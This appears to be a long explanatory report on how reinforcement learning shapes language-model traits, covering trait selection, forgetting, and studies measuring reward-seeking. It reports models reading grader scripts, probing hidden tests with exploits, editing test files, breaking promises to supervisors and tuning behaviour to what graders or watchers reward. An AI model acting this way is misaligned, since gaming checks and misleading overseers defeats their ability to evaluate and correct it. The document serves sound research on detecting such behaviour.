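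When a grader gives more than two scores, the share of honest solutions can rise and then fall as 1/γ increases. Suppose a model's responses start as 60% poor, 38% honest solutions and 2% exploits, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Reward and honesty are positively correlated at first, because most of the responses that earn any reward are honest. The honest share rises from 0.38 to 0.58 at 1/γ = 1 and peaks at about 0.63. It falls to 0.47 by 1/γ = 3 and to 0.11 by 1/γ = 5, when most responses are exploits. Someone who measured the covariance between reward and honesty only before training would correctly predict the rise but miss the fall.

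### Comparing responses to the same prompt

With many prompts, the relevant covariance is the within-prompt covariance, averaged over prompts. The formula for the best policy applies to each prompt separately, and the common training method compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same prompt. A covariance computed by pooling attempts across all prompts can have the wrong sign.

For example, suppose half the prompts are easy, with a pass rate of 80%, and half are hard, with a pass rate of 20%. On the easy prompts, 80% of passing responses and 90% of failing ones are tidy. On the hard prompts, the figures are 20% and 30%. Rewarding passes lowers tidiness overall, because passing responses are less tidy than failing ones on each kind of prompt. The pooled figures show the opposite pattern, with 68% of passes and 42% of failures tidy, mostly because easy prompts get tidier responses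 and account for most of the passes.

### What gradient updates do differently

A real training run takes many small steps rather than jumping to the best policy, and the growth factors in those steps depend on more than the reward. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, works through a toy model with three possible responses. In it, the size of each response's update is proportional to its probability times its advantage (the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average). As a result, the most common of several equally rewarded kinds of response tends to take over, as in Rad and colleagues' equations.

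This changes the predictions for the two coding cases. In case A, sound passes start at 0.3 and tricks at 0.1. Both beat the average reward by 0.6, so their updates are in the ratio 0.18 to 0.06, and sound passes become more common relative to tricks. The best policy under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio of sound passes to tricks at three to one. In case B, sound passes and tricks start equally common and get equal updates on average, but training uses samples, so whichever kind appears more often in the first few groups can become more common. A long run without a penalty could end with soundness well above 0.75 in case A and at almost any value in case B.

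Geodesic also considers a model that can attempt a task faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, or hack it, for a reward of 1. If the two start out equally likely, the model learns to hack. If hacking starts out rare enough, the model learns the faithful solution and keeps it for a while, then turns to hacking as training continues. With sampled updates, training sometimes reinforces an early hack even from starting points that look safe on average. Geodesic says this does not prove that large language models behave the same way.

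Chance limits any forecast based on averages. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch in a puzzle world where the right action was always known exactly. When the right action was rare at the start, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The expected number of groups of attempts in which the right action wins predicted which runs would succeed. About 35 such groups gave even odds of success.

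If an action appears in one attempt in a thousand and wins every time, a run with eight attempts per group would need roughly 4,400 groups to reach 35 wins. The threshold depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model, so 35 can't be assumed for other systems. Near the threshold, a forecast that a habit will reach 50% might match the average across runs but be wrong for every individual run.

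### Testing the equation

Soubki and colleagues began with a policy simple enough to calculate exactly. It covered 512 prompts with 16 possible responses each, all equally likely at first. Every response had a hidden quality that affected its chance of a reward, and some had a trait with no direct effect on the reward. The researchers varied how common the trait was and how strongly it correlated with quality, then ran 2,000 updates. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

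The sum of the selection terms matched the trait's path, which was guaranteed because the Price equation is exact in this setting. Estimating the sum from sampled responses was a more informative test, since nobody can list all the responses of a language model. The final error was at most 0.005 with at least 64 sampled responses per update, and it reached 0.024 with fewer.

The experiment on a real language model used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The model answered four-option multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Except in one set of runs without hints, each prompt included a hint, such as a remark that another person had suggested D. The hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question, and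 the researchers ran each condition three times.

To measure how much a model followed hints, they gave it 512 new questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. They compared how often it chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested that answer with how often it did so when the hint suggested another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1.

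Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The effect of wrong hints stayed near zero for models trained without hints or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. In every condition, the Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change.

The covariance with reward explains most of this pattern. Let the hints be right with probability h, and let the model start by ignoring them and getting a share c of its answers right. Its answer will sometimes agree with the hint by coincidence, and the covariance between agreeing and being right is

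c(1 − c)(4h − 1)/3

This is positive when hints are right more than a quarter of the time, zero at exactly a quarter, and negative below that. At 10%, the formula predicts that models will learn to avoid the hinted answer, but they didn't noticeably do so. That may be because ruling out an option that is right 10% of the time raises a guesser's chances only from 25% to 30%.

Soubki and colleagues call the behaviour sycophancy, which seems too strong. A model that can't do the arithmetic reliably has good reason to copy hints that are right 90% of the time, and the test used only wrong hints. Still, the models learned a habit nobody had asked for, even though the reward had no flaw and was given only for correct answers.

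In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and tracked 15 features, which are patterns of internal activity that a separate tool had identified. Before training, five of the features correlated positively with correct answers, five correlated negatively and five had almost no correlation. To keep the transmission term at zero, they trained only the layers after the one where they measured the features.

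Over 20 updates, the first five features generally became more active, the next five less active, and the rest stayed near their starting levels overall. The Price estimates correlated with the measured changes at 0.98. The correlations at the start are more useful for planning a run, because they indicated the direction of the later changes, though they were less informative about the size. The features levelled off after three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving.

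### From accounting to forecasting

Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not forecast them, despite the 0.98 correlation. Their estimate for each update requires the updated model, because it uses the new probability of each old response. Once that model exists, one could measure the trait by sampling from it. One can also use the equation to attribute the change to particular responses and, for internal traits, to separate selection from changes in how the network represents things. Soubki and colleagues recommend tracking unwanted traits throughout a run, which doesn't require the equation.

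Forecasting the shift requires an assumption about how reward turns into growth. One option is the replicator equation from biology, which Rad and colleagues' model of training closely follows. Under this equation, the average trait changes at a rate proportional to Cov(r, s), as it does under the KL penalty. All the inputs are available before the run starts.

A forecast like this tests the idea more strictly than matching changes after the fact, because it can fail. Forecasting is harder for long runs because the covariances measured at the start have more time to change. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes four weeks of reinforcement learning in which a 501-billion-parameter model produced over 100 million attempts.

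The selection term also lumps together every reason for a response's growth. It can't separate a habit that earns reward from one that merely accompanies it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to identify the causes. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, and reports that the framework held up across different training pipelines and models. (*Physics of RL* formalises a related idea, that training in diverse environments might favour general strategies such as reward-seeking.)

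If such measurements prove reliable, they could help a developer more than the covariance alone. It is useful to know that a bad habit will spread, but to change the training, the developer needs to know which part of it is responsible.

### Prompts outside the training set

All the forecasts so far rely on reward and trait occurring together in responses to the same prompts. But the worry is often about an ability that the training responses don't show. For example, a laboratory that trains a model to fix bugs may want to know whether the model will get worse at explaining science. The Price equation still holds for the science prompts, but they have no reward to substitute for w. The forecast therefore depends on how an update on one prompt changes the probabilities of responses to another.

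For a small, plain gradient step, the change in the log-probability of a response to a new prompt is roughly

learning rate × sum over training attempts of (weight × overlap)

An attempt's weight in the update is positive if it beat its group's average. The overlap between a training attempt and a new response is the dot product of their gradients. It is large when the parameter changes that make the attempt more likely also make the new response more likely. A trait therefore becomes more common on new prompts if the responses that show it overlap more with winning attempts, and less with losing ones, than other responses do. Rewards determine the weights, but the overlaps depend on the network. If the overlaps between bug-fixing and science are zero, training on one doesn't change the other, however strong the reward is.

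The hint experiment is a clear case of overlap. Copying a wrong hint never earned a reward, so if the policy could adjust freely on every prompt, training would have increased copying where the hint was right and reduced it where the hint was wrong. But the two kinds of prompt look almost the same, and a model can only tell them apart by doing the arithmetic. The models learned to copy hints on both, even though the reward discouraged copying wrong ones.

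Overlap can be harder to see than that. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judge models scored other models' responses to number tasks, and training on those scores passed traits from the judges to the other models. In one set of 96 runs, the trait transferred even though the trained policies ended with a KL of only 0.089. Checking the number sequences for signs of a persona or measuring the KL would probably have given little warning.

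Geodesic uses a toy model to illustrate the problem. The model mixes three ways of thinking about a task. One usually fails. The other two succeed equally often on the training tasks, but only one of them also works in new situations. Geodesic ran the same training from three starting mixtures. Success rates were indistinguishable throughout training, but only the run that started with more of the reliable way of thinking did well on the new tasks.

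## Checking whether a trained model directs its own effort

A trained model working on a long job has something like a stock of hours to divide between tasks, though a model in training does not. A coding agent, a model that runs commands and edits files by itself, usually works under a limit on tokens, time or tool calls (each use of a program such as a file search). A call used to look for the hidden tests can't be used to fix the bug, so for the agent, doing the job and satisfying the check are substitutes.

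### How an agent might divide its budget

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a firm that hands computing capacity A to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and the rest, b, into raising a proxy score, for instance by passing an evaluation without delivering the software. The owner knows what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses b to maximise

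m·Π(A − b) + ψ·log(1 + b/b₀)

Here Π is the firm's profit from useful work, and m is the share of that profit the firm can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide loss. ψ is the weight the agent puts on the proxy score, and b₀ controls how quickly the returns to diversion diminish. The agent diverts capacity until the next unit would add as much to retained profit as to the proxy:

m·Πₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b)

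where Πₐ is the marginal profit from useful work.

If every unit of useful work adds the same profit, v, the condition becomes b = ψ/(m·v) − b₀. With a capacity of 10, ψ at 3 and the other values at 1, the agent diverts 2 units of effort to the proxy. It diverts only 0.5 if useful work is twice as profitable, and none if it is three times as profitable. If v stays at 1 but the firm expects to keep only three quarters of its profit, the agent diverts 3. Extra capacity would all go into useful work in this case, but some would go to the proxy if useful work had diminishing returns, as in Pinter's main version.

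The contractor in the 1991 paper shifts all his hours to meeting the deadline for even the smallest bonus. Pinter's agent shifts its effort more gradually, because effort spent on the proxy has diminishing returns. It also values profit for its own sake, which has the same effect as a worker's motivation apart from pay. An agent that valued only the proxy score would put all its effort into raising that score.

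Pinter mainly studies what happens when many firms use such agents. Widespread diversion makes useful AI work scarce, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which draws the agents back to it. But diversion also raises the chance of the economy-wide loss, which reduces profits without changing the proxy score. This encourages more diversion, and the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of it. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values to estimate the magnitudes. Their central answers implied relatively little diversion, but these are guesses, not measurements of how any agent behaves.

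Pinter assumes that the agent has this objective and knows enough to weigh the proxy against profit. A trained model might instead spend part of its budget on the check from habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) mention in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol packed exploits into its intermediate submissions on one task to learn about the hidden tests. They also report that versions of OpenAI's o3 model looked for the grader or read its script in up to a third of samples on some tests. Either behavior could be a habit that training reinforced because it tended to precede high scores.

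A model that works for reward should move its effort elsewhere once it learns that certain tests no longer affect the result, whereas a model with a fixed habit will keep looking for those tests.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a way to measure this. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition applies whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal either kind, because when the grader rewards doing the job, a reward-seeker acts the same as a model that simply does the job.

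A model's written reasoning doesn't reveal all the effort it directs at a grader. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Stating a grader's preference in the prompt can also fail as a check, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and do what it thinks the real evaluator wants. In one example, GPT-5.5 did this and wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

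The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. For each invented fact, they generated about 4,600 news articles, memos, papers and other documents that treat it as true, and trained the model to predict the text. One invented fact was that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code with single quotation marks. The documents describe what someone prefers but never show an AI system acting on that preference, so the model can't just copy the behaviour.

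Teaching one belief at a time didn't work. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. A model that cared only about users could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

The solution was to put the two parties in conflict. In one copy of the model, the documents say that the grader wants feature f and another party wants the opposite. In a second copy, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

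gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. For most of the features, such as single or double quotation marks, neither option made the code better. The competing preferences came from users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python exercises, the gaps identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and add that the original model already leaned towards the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the method's one clear miss was towards finding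 reward-seeking.

### What the test found in o3 and two other models

The o3 experiments used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, whichever party the grader was compared with. The increase was clear on short Python exercises and less certain on some longer tasks. The gaps stayed small when the researchers compared two parties other than the grader.

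Another experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. In one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

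The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so most of the gap came from the other copy becoming more honest. That copy kept its promise even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late one.

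Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how often each model built lists in the style that the grader was supposed to prefer, before and after this training.

| Model | Behaviour | Gap in the grader's favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 16 |
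| o3, late checkpoint | Breaking a promise | 78 |
| gpt-oss-120b, original | Coding style | 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b, after learning to hack | Coding style | 86 |
| Kimi K2.5, original | Coding style | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5, after learning to hack | Coding style | 15 |

The documents never mention editing tests, so the two retrained models seem to have learned something broader than one exploit. The smaller change in Kimi is consistent with Redwood's impression that it had acquired a weaker tendency to hack. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, explains that hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model could learn to mark difficult tests as skipped without representing a grader, and a reward-seeker could behave well if it believes that good behaviour earns reward.

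Later o3 checkpoints may have shown the trend because they were better at recalling the documents. The small gaps between the other parties don't rule this out, because a model that ranks users and the leadership equally will show no gap between them however good its recall is. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation separately, along with longer reasoning and several others, and found that none adequately explained the change. However, the trend comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks.

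It is also unclear how much this tendency matters in released models. A reader's comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a post about the study, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of grader awareness lowered its reward in training, but mainly by changing habits of style and presentation. In the same discussion, one of the study's authors suspects that false documents may stop working on more capable models, which could notice the inconsistencies.

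### The attempt to repeat it on Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or training on tasks that a program can check.) The effect did not appear.

This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks turns any model into a reward-seeker. It doesn't contradict the o3 result, because the two models differ in several ways. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as gpt-oss-120b. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, however, since the original Kimi K2.5 has around a trillion parameters and a gap of only 2 points. (Its gap is hard to compare with those of the OpenAI models, because the documents concerned OpenAI's grader and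 leadership.)

The amount of training may matter more. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracks how often the model remarks that it is being tested. Such remarks were almost absent during pretraining. They increased when the developers trained the model on example answers, dropped sharply when they trained it on preferences between answers, and increased again during reinforcement learning. The rate roughly doubled from Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1, whose 32-billion-parameter versions differ only in that 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. A model needs some idea that it is being graded before it can work for the grader, though it can notice a test without doing so. Olmo may not have been trained enough to produce a result like o3's.

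The documents could also be the reason for a failure to find the effect. Højmark and colleagues revised theirs extensively, and warn that a null result on a new model may only mean that the method needs more adjustment. One check would be to train a version of Olmo to please its grader, as they did with gpt-oss-120b. If the same documents revealed that tendency in the trained version, a null result for the ordinary model would be much more convincing.

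### Why more varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trick that works on one kind of task gains strength only when training includes that task, but a habit of asking what the grader wants could be useful on all of them. Suppose a run makes 1,000 updates, spread evenly over N kinds of task, and an update on one kind counts for a fraction τ of an update on each of the others. The effective practice on each kind is then

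(1,000/N) × [1 + (N − 1)·τ]

If 1,000 updates are split evenly across 10 kinds of task, a trick that doesn't transfer gets the equivalent of 100 updates on each kind, while a habit with τ at 0.1 gets 190. If the same 1,000 are split across 100 kinds, the trick gets 10 and the habit gets 109. The habit's advantage grows from about twofold to about elevenfold.

*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model. Each attempt at a task either includes reasoning about reward or doesn't, and each approach has its own level of skill, which improves with practice. On a single kind of task, reasoning about reward can become dominant if it starts with a higher success rate and the direct approach doesn't catch up quickly. It can also become dominant from an equal start if its skill grows much faster. Adding more kinds of task strengthens whichever approach transfers better.

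If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage in skill, training on enough kinds of task can make it dominate even when it is initially very rare. The number of kinds needed follows roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of such reasoning multiplies that number by about the same factor. Apollo Research reaches a similar prediction with Trait Selection Decomposition, for training that becomes more varied while compute stays fixed.

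The argument holds only if a model earns more reward, on average, by reasoning about reward. When the instructions are clear and the grader is sound, doing what the user asks already earns full marks, and thinking about the grader only uses up tokens. One reader of *Physics of RL* objects that the toy model leaves out this kind of overhead. If reward-seeking still depends on being able to do each task, a model might gain more from getting better at the tasks. Another point in the discussion is that arithmetic is also useful across many tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Training on varied tasks favours general skills of every kind, including the ones developers want.

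The toy model also assumes that practising a task directly doesn't help the trained model when it attempts the task by reasoning about reward. This assumption is probably unrealistic, but relaxing it would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since the trained model could use skills it had learned without reasoning about reward.

The o3 experiments compare stages of one run, not runs with more or less varied environments, so they don't test the prediction. *Physics of RL* proposes a suitable experiment on small models. Researchers would first make reward-seeking fairly common and useful, then train on different subsets of environments to see whether reward-seeking takes over more easily when there are more environments.

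### Acting on beliefs about the grader

Side effects of selection, such as the unscored traits that Soubki and colleagues tracked, depend on past rewards. A model that has become a reward-seeker instead acts on its current beliefs about the grader. The two late copies of o3 had the same history of rewards because they came from the same reinforcement learning run. The documents that distinguished them offered no reward for keeping or breaking a promise, yet their rates of breaking it differed by 78 percentage points.

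The relevant pay rate in equation 7 would then be the one the model believes in, regardless of what the laboratory set. This could distort the model's work on tasks that were never part of training. Suppose a developer asks a coding model for a written report. A reward-seeking model might guess that an automatic checker counts citations and fill the report with weak ones, even though no training run had scored its reports. If a model's only bad habit were skipping difficult tests, that habit would not affect the report.

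A model's beliefs about how it is judged can also make it look better than it is. If a laboratory has maintainers judge the tidiness of a model's code, a reward-seeking model that infers this may write tidier code for them than for a customer. Correcting bad behaviour through more training has a similar weakness, because the model may learn only that the behaviour is penalised where someone checks for it.

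## Measuring whether training on a score lowers or raises other abilities

In the multitask model, a strong incentive does harm only if the measured work displaces something valuable. The equivalent for a language model is the cross-effect, which is how much training on a score changes an ability the score doesn't measure. Experiments have found both positive and negative cross-effects, sometimes for the same ability in two different models, so a laboratory has to measure the effects in its own models.

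### How to measure a cross-effect

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) measure the gain, which is the rise in accuracy on the trained task, and the drop, which is the average fall in accuracy on a set of other tasks. To see how the drop depends on training, a laboratory can start several runs from one checkpoint, each with a different incentive strength or learning rate (the size of each parameter update). It can then test every run at regular intervals on the same set of tasks left out of training.

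Comparing a trained model only with its starting point can mislead, because almost any further training changes how a model formats its answers and when it stops writing. A control run takes the same number of updates on other data. The difference between the trained model and the control then shows what this particular score did. (A run with a constant reward is no use as a control, since it leaves the model much as it was.)

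Two studies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, show how much the measured benefit of training can depend on the untrained model's score. Both used reinforcement learning on mathematics and then tested the model on ACPBench, a benchmark of reasoning about plans. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise from 10.7% to 65.4%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 54.3% to 66.1%. The trained models scored almost the same, but the apparent benefit is about 55 points in the first study and 12 in the second. Both studies started from the same model, so the difference in starting scores probably comes from how each study prompted it or read its answers. A control that had learned the answer format from other data would have removed much of this problem.

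Scores on small tests are noisy. ToolUse, which checks whether a model calls the right program with the right arguments, has 97 tasks. Cheng and colleagues' model fell from 30.9% to 22.7% on it, or from 30 correct answers to 22. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 percentage points. Results also vary between training runs. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained with three random seeds, and their gain on ToolUse had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A confidence interval for a change in score has to allow for both the choice of test items and the variation between runs.

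Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that didn't require testing old abilities. They tracked how far the parameters had moved and how well the model fitted the new task, but neither measure distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the others. A smaller set of tests worked better. In a chemistry experiment, three of nine categories (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests) led to the same choice of training settings as all nine. The same three also gave the right choice for two other tasks. This works because most of the nine scores rose and fell together, so the smaller set is unlikely to detect a loss in an ability that changes separately, such as writing tidy code.

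### What mathematics training did to other abilities

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 updates. Gemma, a Google model, had already been trained to follow instructions. In a third run, they added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training. The table gives the change in percentage points on ten of their 18 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma, maths |
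|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | +18.8 | +31.9 | +2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | +5.9 | +7.3 | +0.3 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | +41.8 | +49.3 | +26.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +11.8 | +17.8 | −4.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | +4.9 | +7.3 | −2.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | +13.5 | +21.7 | −8.4 |
| ToolUse (calling programs) | −8.2 | −10.3 | +9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | −6.6 | −9.5 | −1.2 |
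| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | −6.7 | −5.2 | −1.0 |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | −7.7 | −3.4 | −1.2 |

After maths training, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Gemma on four. Qwen also gained far more in mathematics, so a large gain on the trained task isn't a sign of greater harm elsewhere. Qwen's scores on the 14 benchmarks rose by an average of 3.4 points, but by only 0.5 without CoQA, on which it had scored just 11.8% before the maths training.

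One ToolUse failure shows what a lost ability can look like. The prompt was a request for facts about axolotls, and the original Qwen made a single correct call to the program that supplies them. After maths training, the model made the same correct call but didn't stop there. It wrote a request for the program's output, simulated more of the exchange and repeated the call, so the grader marked the response wrong.

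Training the same model on the same data can lower other abilities in one study and raise them in another. Cheng and colleagues took their problems from Huan and colleagues' collection, yet Huan and colleagues found small improvements on IFEval (+0.8) and HaluEval (+5.0). Huan and colleagues' model also scored higher on AIME 2024, at 55.7% compared with 33.1% for Cheng and colleagues' model. Neither study gives error bars for these scores, and differences in training settings or in testing could each explain the reversal. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that maths training generally helped with other mathematics and transferred little to code or science. The largest models, especially those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at a type of logic puzzle.

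Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation based on shared skills, in which a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training makes the strategies that solve the maths problems more likely, and this change carries over to other prompts that the network represents similarly. Suppose a model works through a planning problem step by step 40% of the time and answers at once otherwise, and only the step-by-step approach succeeds. If maths training leaves only step-by-step work, success rises from 40% to 100%. But if a tool-use prompt requires one short call, which the model gives 30% of the time before training, the same shift lowers success from 30% to zero. Real gains and losses are less extreme, but both come from strengthening the same strategy.

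### Conflicting gradients and overwriting

Gradients can overlap between whole tasks, just as they do between responses to different prompts. A small update that lowers one task's loss (the error that training reduces) also helps another task if their gradients point in similar directions, and hurts it if they point in opposing directions. If the gradients are at right angles, the update has little effect on the other task.

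*MorphAct* (2026) measured how training on one task affects others in models that control robots. In the part of the network that processes images and language, gradients from different tasks pointed in opposing directions in 47.8% of comparisons. But so did gradients from different batches of the same task in 38.9% of comparisons. Much of the apparent conflict was therefore variation between samples. The researchers then made one real update for each task. Each update raised the loss on between 22 and 46 of the 64 other tasks, with a median of 32.

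A long run of training on one task can lower ability at another even when the two tasks' gradients are almost at right angles. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, one after another. Its maths score rose from 59.6 after the code stage to 66.5 after the maths stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. In a separate run that mixed all four domains, the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed almost at right angles throughout.

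The missing piece is curvature. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the maths loss changes by about

g · δ + ½·δᵀHδ

where g is the maths gradient before the move and H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Once maths training has nearly converged, g is close to zero and the first term is small. The second can still be large, because the parameters sit near the bottom of a valley and almost any step leads uphill. Ding and colleagues found that the maths loss curved four to seven times more sharply along the direction they had selected as likely to do damage than along comparable random directions.

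They also found that the neurons that changed most in training overlapped little between domains, but mathematics and question answering used many of the same neurons when producing answers. Where both kinds of training had substantially changed the same neurons, the changes conflicted in some early layers and agreed in some later ones. The changes from training on code and on mathematics mostly agreed across the layers.

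Later training had disturbed the maths ability without erasing it. A little more maths training raised the score to 66.0, almost its earlier level. Undoing the later changes in a small, selected part of the network recovered 57% of the maths accuracy lost in training on question answering, without any retraining.

### Forgetting under imitation and under reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, usually written by people or by another model. Several studies have found that it damages other abilities more than reinforcement learning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. As the score on the new task rose, older abilities barely changed under reinforcement learning but fell under supervised fine-tuning,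 most steeply when the new task was mathematics.

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most cases, so they attribute the pattern to reinforcement learning's use of responses the model has just produced. Strengthening something a model already does requires less change than training it to copy another writer's responses. Imitation caused much less forgetting when the researchers gathered fresh examples from the model at the start of each pass through the data.

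The way updates are calculated is another reason tasks interfere less under reinforcement learning than under imitation. Reinforcement learning compares attempts within a group, so the attempts' weights add up to zero and any component shared by all their gradients cancels out, whereas imitation averages over its examples and keeps that component. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) develops this into a theory. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, measured parameter changes 10 to 100 times larger under imitation than under reinforcement learning.

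Joshi and colleagues think training settings account for much of the reported difference. On ToolUse, they found two imitation runs whose scores on the new task differed by only 1 point, but the run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches kept 9.3 points more of its older abilities. In one of Chen and colleagues' worst cases of forgetting, different settings let imitation match reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss of other abilities.

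On the chemistry task, the settings with the highest new-task accuracy raised it by 36.8 points and lowered accuracy on old tasks by 8.5 points. The settings with the best total of new and old accuracy gave a gain of 34.6 points and a drop of 1.4. The first settings therefore gained 2.2 more points on the new task but lost 7.1 more on the old ones.

Careful tuning didn't always close the gap. On American bar exam questions, the best imitation run gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9. A method that trains on the model's own responses, guided by a copy that has seen the example answer, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Training on fresh responses from the model seems to help on some tasks, but comparing methods at a single learning rate can easily exaggerate the benefit.

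That caution applies to Cheng and colleagues' imitation runs, in which Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen on ten. Both models scored zero on a multiple-choice chemistry test. Guessing would score higher, so they had probably stopped giving answers the grader could read. On the two tests that Cheng and colleagues scored from the model's probabilities instead of a written answer, Gemma lost only 5 and 9 points. Joshi and colleagues likewise found most of the forgetting on tests that require a written response. An answer in the wrong form may be as useless to a customer as a wrong answer, but it is probably easier to fix.

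Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that a laboratory could predict forgetting from the KL distance between the old and new policies, measured only on the training task. The distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. Later results are less consistent. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), forgetting increased with KL distance on one dataset and often decreased with it on another, though each correlation rests on six runs. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning model that kept more of its abilities than an imitation model despite a larger KL distance. The distance is worth recording, but it can't replace tests of the abilities themselves.

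### One attempt against many

Reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of responses that a model gives to the same problem. Researchers measure this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If the chance of success on a single attempt is R, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − R)ᴺ

Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 1% of the time. Training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average success on one attempt rises from 30.5% to 45%, but Pass@1024 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

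Cheng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to every problem before and after maths training.

| Benchmark and model | One attempt, before and after (%) | 1,024 attempts, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen | 73.0 and 87.1 | 97.8 and 96.6 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7 and 33.5 | 90.0 and 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0 and 24.0 | 76.7 and 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, Gemma | 18.1 and 20.5 | 66.7 and 60.0 |
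| BoxNet (planning puzzles), Qwen | 3.8 and 9.9 | 34.0 and 51.0 |
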